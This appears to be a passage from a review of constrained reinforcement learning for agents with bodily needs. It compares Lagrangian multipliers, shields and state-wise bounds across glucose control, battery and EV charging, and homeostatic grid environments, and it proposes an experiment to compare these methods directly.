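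A trained policy can transfer poorly to another body. Kwon and colleagues trained each policy on one patient and tested it on nine others with different physiology. With PPO-Lagrangian, the share of time in range fell from 85.3% on the training patient to 75.2% on the new ones. Six of the other algorithms lost between 8 and 13 percentage points, and the seventh did badly on every patient. A limit that holds for one battery could similarly fail for an older battery that drains faster.

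The researchers then added a shield, which predicts glucose over the next two hours and discourages actions likely to take it out of range. For patients with type 2 diabetes and an insulin pump, the shield raised time in range under PPO-Lagrangian from about 79% to 93%. For patients without a pump, it helped less and made glucose more variable. A simpler shield with fixed rules often made results worse. It gave a large dose of insulin when glucose was high. This pushed glucose too low and triggered a rescue meal, which raised glucose again.

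The paper plots the average cost during five million steps of training but doesn't count violations from the first simulated day. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) provides another medical environment, for sepsis treatment, in which researchers can train PPO-Lagrangian. It measures safety by blood lactate and bases the reward on a separate score of organ failure, so it separates the need from the task more clearly.

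### Charging batteries and vehicles

Several projects apply constrained learning to electric vehicle charging, although their constraints are less like set points. *Safe and Sustainable Electric Bus Charging Scheduling with Constrained Hierarchical DRL* (2025) uses ordinary PPO-Lagrangian to schedule bus charging within a limit on expected safety cost. *Power Setpoint Tracking for Large-Scale EV Charging* (2026) uses two multipliers for a fleet of cars. One sets the penalty for overloading transformers, and the other sets the penalty for cars leaving without enough charge. A proportional-integral controller adjusts both multipliers.

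The limit on transformer overload is zero, but the cost includes only overload that charging can cause, not overload from other demand alone. This avoids one of the problems in the heated house, where the multiplier kept rising because of violations that no policy could prevent. A designer of homeostatic agents could also exclude from the cost any deviations that the agent can't avoid, such as a low battery during its first trip to the dock.

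A charging requirement that applies at departure is still easier to meet than a need. The car can be nearly empty all night as long as it is ready in the morning, while a warehouse robot has to manage its charge while it works throughout the day.

*Balancing SoC in Battery Cells using Safe Action Perturbations* (2025) takes a state-wise approach to fast charging. The policy observes temperature, voltage and charge, and proposes a current. If a second network predicts that the current is unsafe, an optimization step finds a safe one. The method uses no multiplier, and its protection depends on how accurately the second network identifies unsafe currents.

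### Agents with explicit needs

Agents designed around homeostasis generally use penalties, drive reduction or built-in rules. In *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, Pihlakas and Pyykkö (2024) built eight main test environments on a grid. In the one most relevant here, an agent needs food and drink and can also collect gold. Too little or too much of either food or drink lowers its score. Every piece of gold adds to the score, with no upper limit. The agent observes its internal levels, and the environment records each part of the score separately.

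Pihlakas likens homeostatic needs to constraints, but the environments use penalties without a learned multiplier. The 2024 baselines for these environments are a random agent and an agent with handwritten rules. Neither learns, so their scores give a rough range but don't show how a trained agent would divide its time between food, drink and gold.

*Learning Goal-based Movement via Motivational-based Models in Cognitive Mobile Robots* (Berto, Costa and colleagues, 2023) is an earlier example. A simulated robot had to keep its battery near a desired level and learn by exploring how much energy each charging spot provided. It used Q-learning, which estimates the long-term value of each action, and its reward was the reduction in its energy drive. A second version added a reward for "pleasure" at particular spots, much like the bonus for palatable food in Keramati and Gutkin's model.

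Pleasure changed behaviour most when the battery drained slowly. When survival was at risk, neither pleasure nor the preferred charge level affected the robot's behaviour. This happened without a constraint or a multiplier, but it depends on the size of the bonus relative to the drive. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) also uses no constraint. Its motivational signal is a sum of the battery's deficit and the elapsed mission time, with fixed weights.

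*AIvilization v0* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses built-in rules to limit what agents can do in an online society. The society has had tens of thousands of agents, controlled by large language models, that study, work and trade. Each agent's state includes energy, satiety and health. An action is possible only if it passes four checks, on physiology, inventory, the market, and access to jobs and education. For instance, production requires enough energy and satiety as well as the right materials. Before acting, an agent simulates its plan against these rules and repairs any step that would fail.

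The physiological check applies at every action, but it isn't a state-wise constraint on the need, because it can stop an exhausted worker from working without preventing the exhaustion. An agent may learn to eat only because hunger blocks its plans. The controlled experiments by Fan and colleagues compare designs of the agents' planning system, so they don't test how well the rules protect the agents' needs.

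### What a direct test would compare

The building experiment by Chen and colleagues comes closest to a direct test because it compares a fixed weight, a learned multiplier and a bound at every step on the same task. But the first evaluation came after about 50,000 steps, or 174 days in one building. A forager that starves after 20 steps without food, like Yoshida's, could die 2,500 times in that many steps. A cold building can also still run its heater, whereas *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* emphasizes that a homeostatic agent has a vulnerable body, which becomes harder to look after as its condition worsens.

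The food, drink and gold environment of Pihlakas and Pyykkö would suit a more direct test. Gold would be the task reward, and each deficiency or excess would have its own cost. The experimenter could make hunger slow the agent down and make extreme levels fatal, with the cost continuing after death. All agents should have the same network, observations and amount of training, and they would differ only in how they handle the needs:

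- **Fixed weights.** The experimenter would test a wide range of weights, including the final values of the learned multipliers, held constant from the start. The last of these would show whether adaptation itself helps.
- **Learned multipliers.** Each limit should be slightly above the lowest cost that a single policy can achieve for all the needs together. This avoids the endless rise seen in the heated house. The test should include both the ordinary update and a well-tuned PID controller.
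- **A state-wise bound.** On a small grid, the experimenter can calculate the level of food or water at which the agent must turn back. One version would use this exact filter, and another would have to learn the filter from experience, since the exact version has information that the other agents lack.

The experimenter should log every step from the first episode, with exploration turned on. Chen and colleagues evaluated each policy's average action, which can be safer than the varied actions it takes while learning. The main measurements would be deaths, time outside each band, and total excess over each limit, without subtracting for periods within the limit. Comparing the gold collected over the same steps would show how much is lost for safety under each method.

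After training, the experimenter could make food run down faster, much as Kwon and colleagues moved their policies to new patients. One version of the multiplier agent would keep its policy fixed, while another would take the multipliers as inputs and keep updating them. This would test whether continuing to update the multipliers protects a need when the body changes.

Each method would need at least ten runs. In the building experiment, the two long runs with a multiplier ended with total losses of 0.021 and 0.035. That difference is larger than the one between the average results for the fixed weight and the projection.
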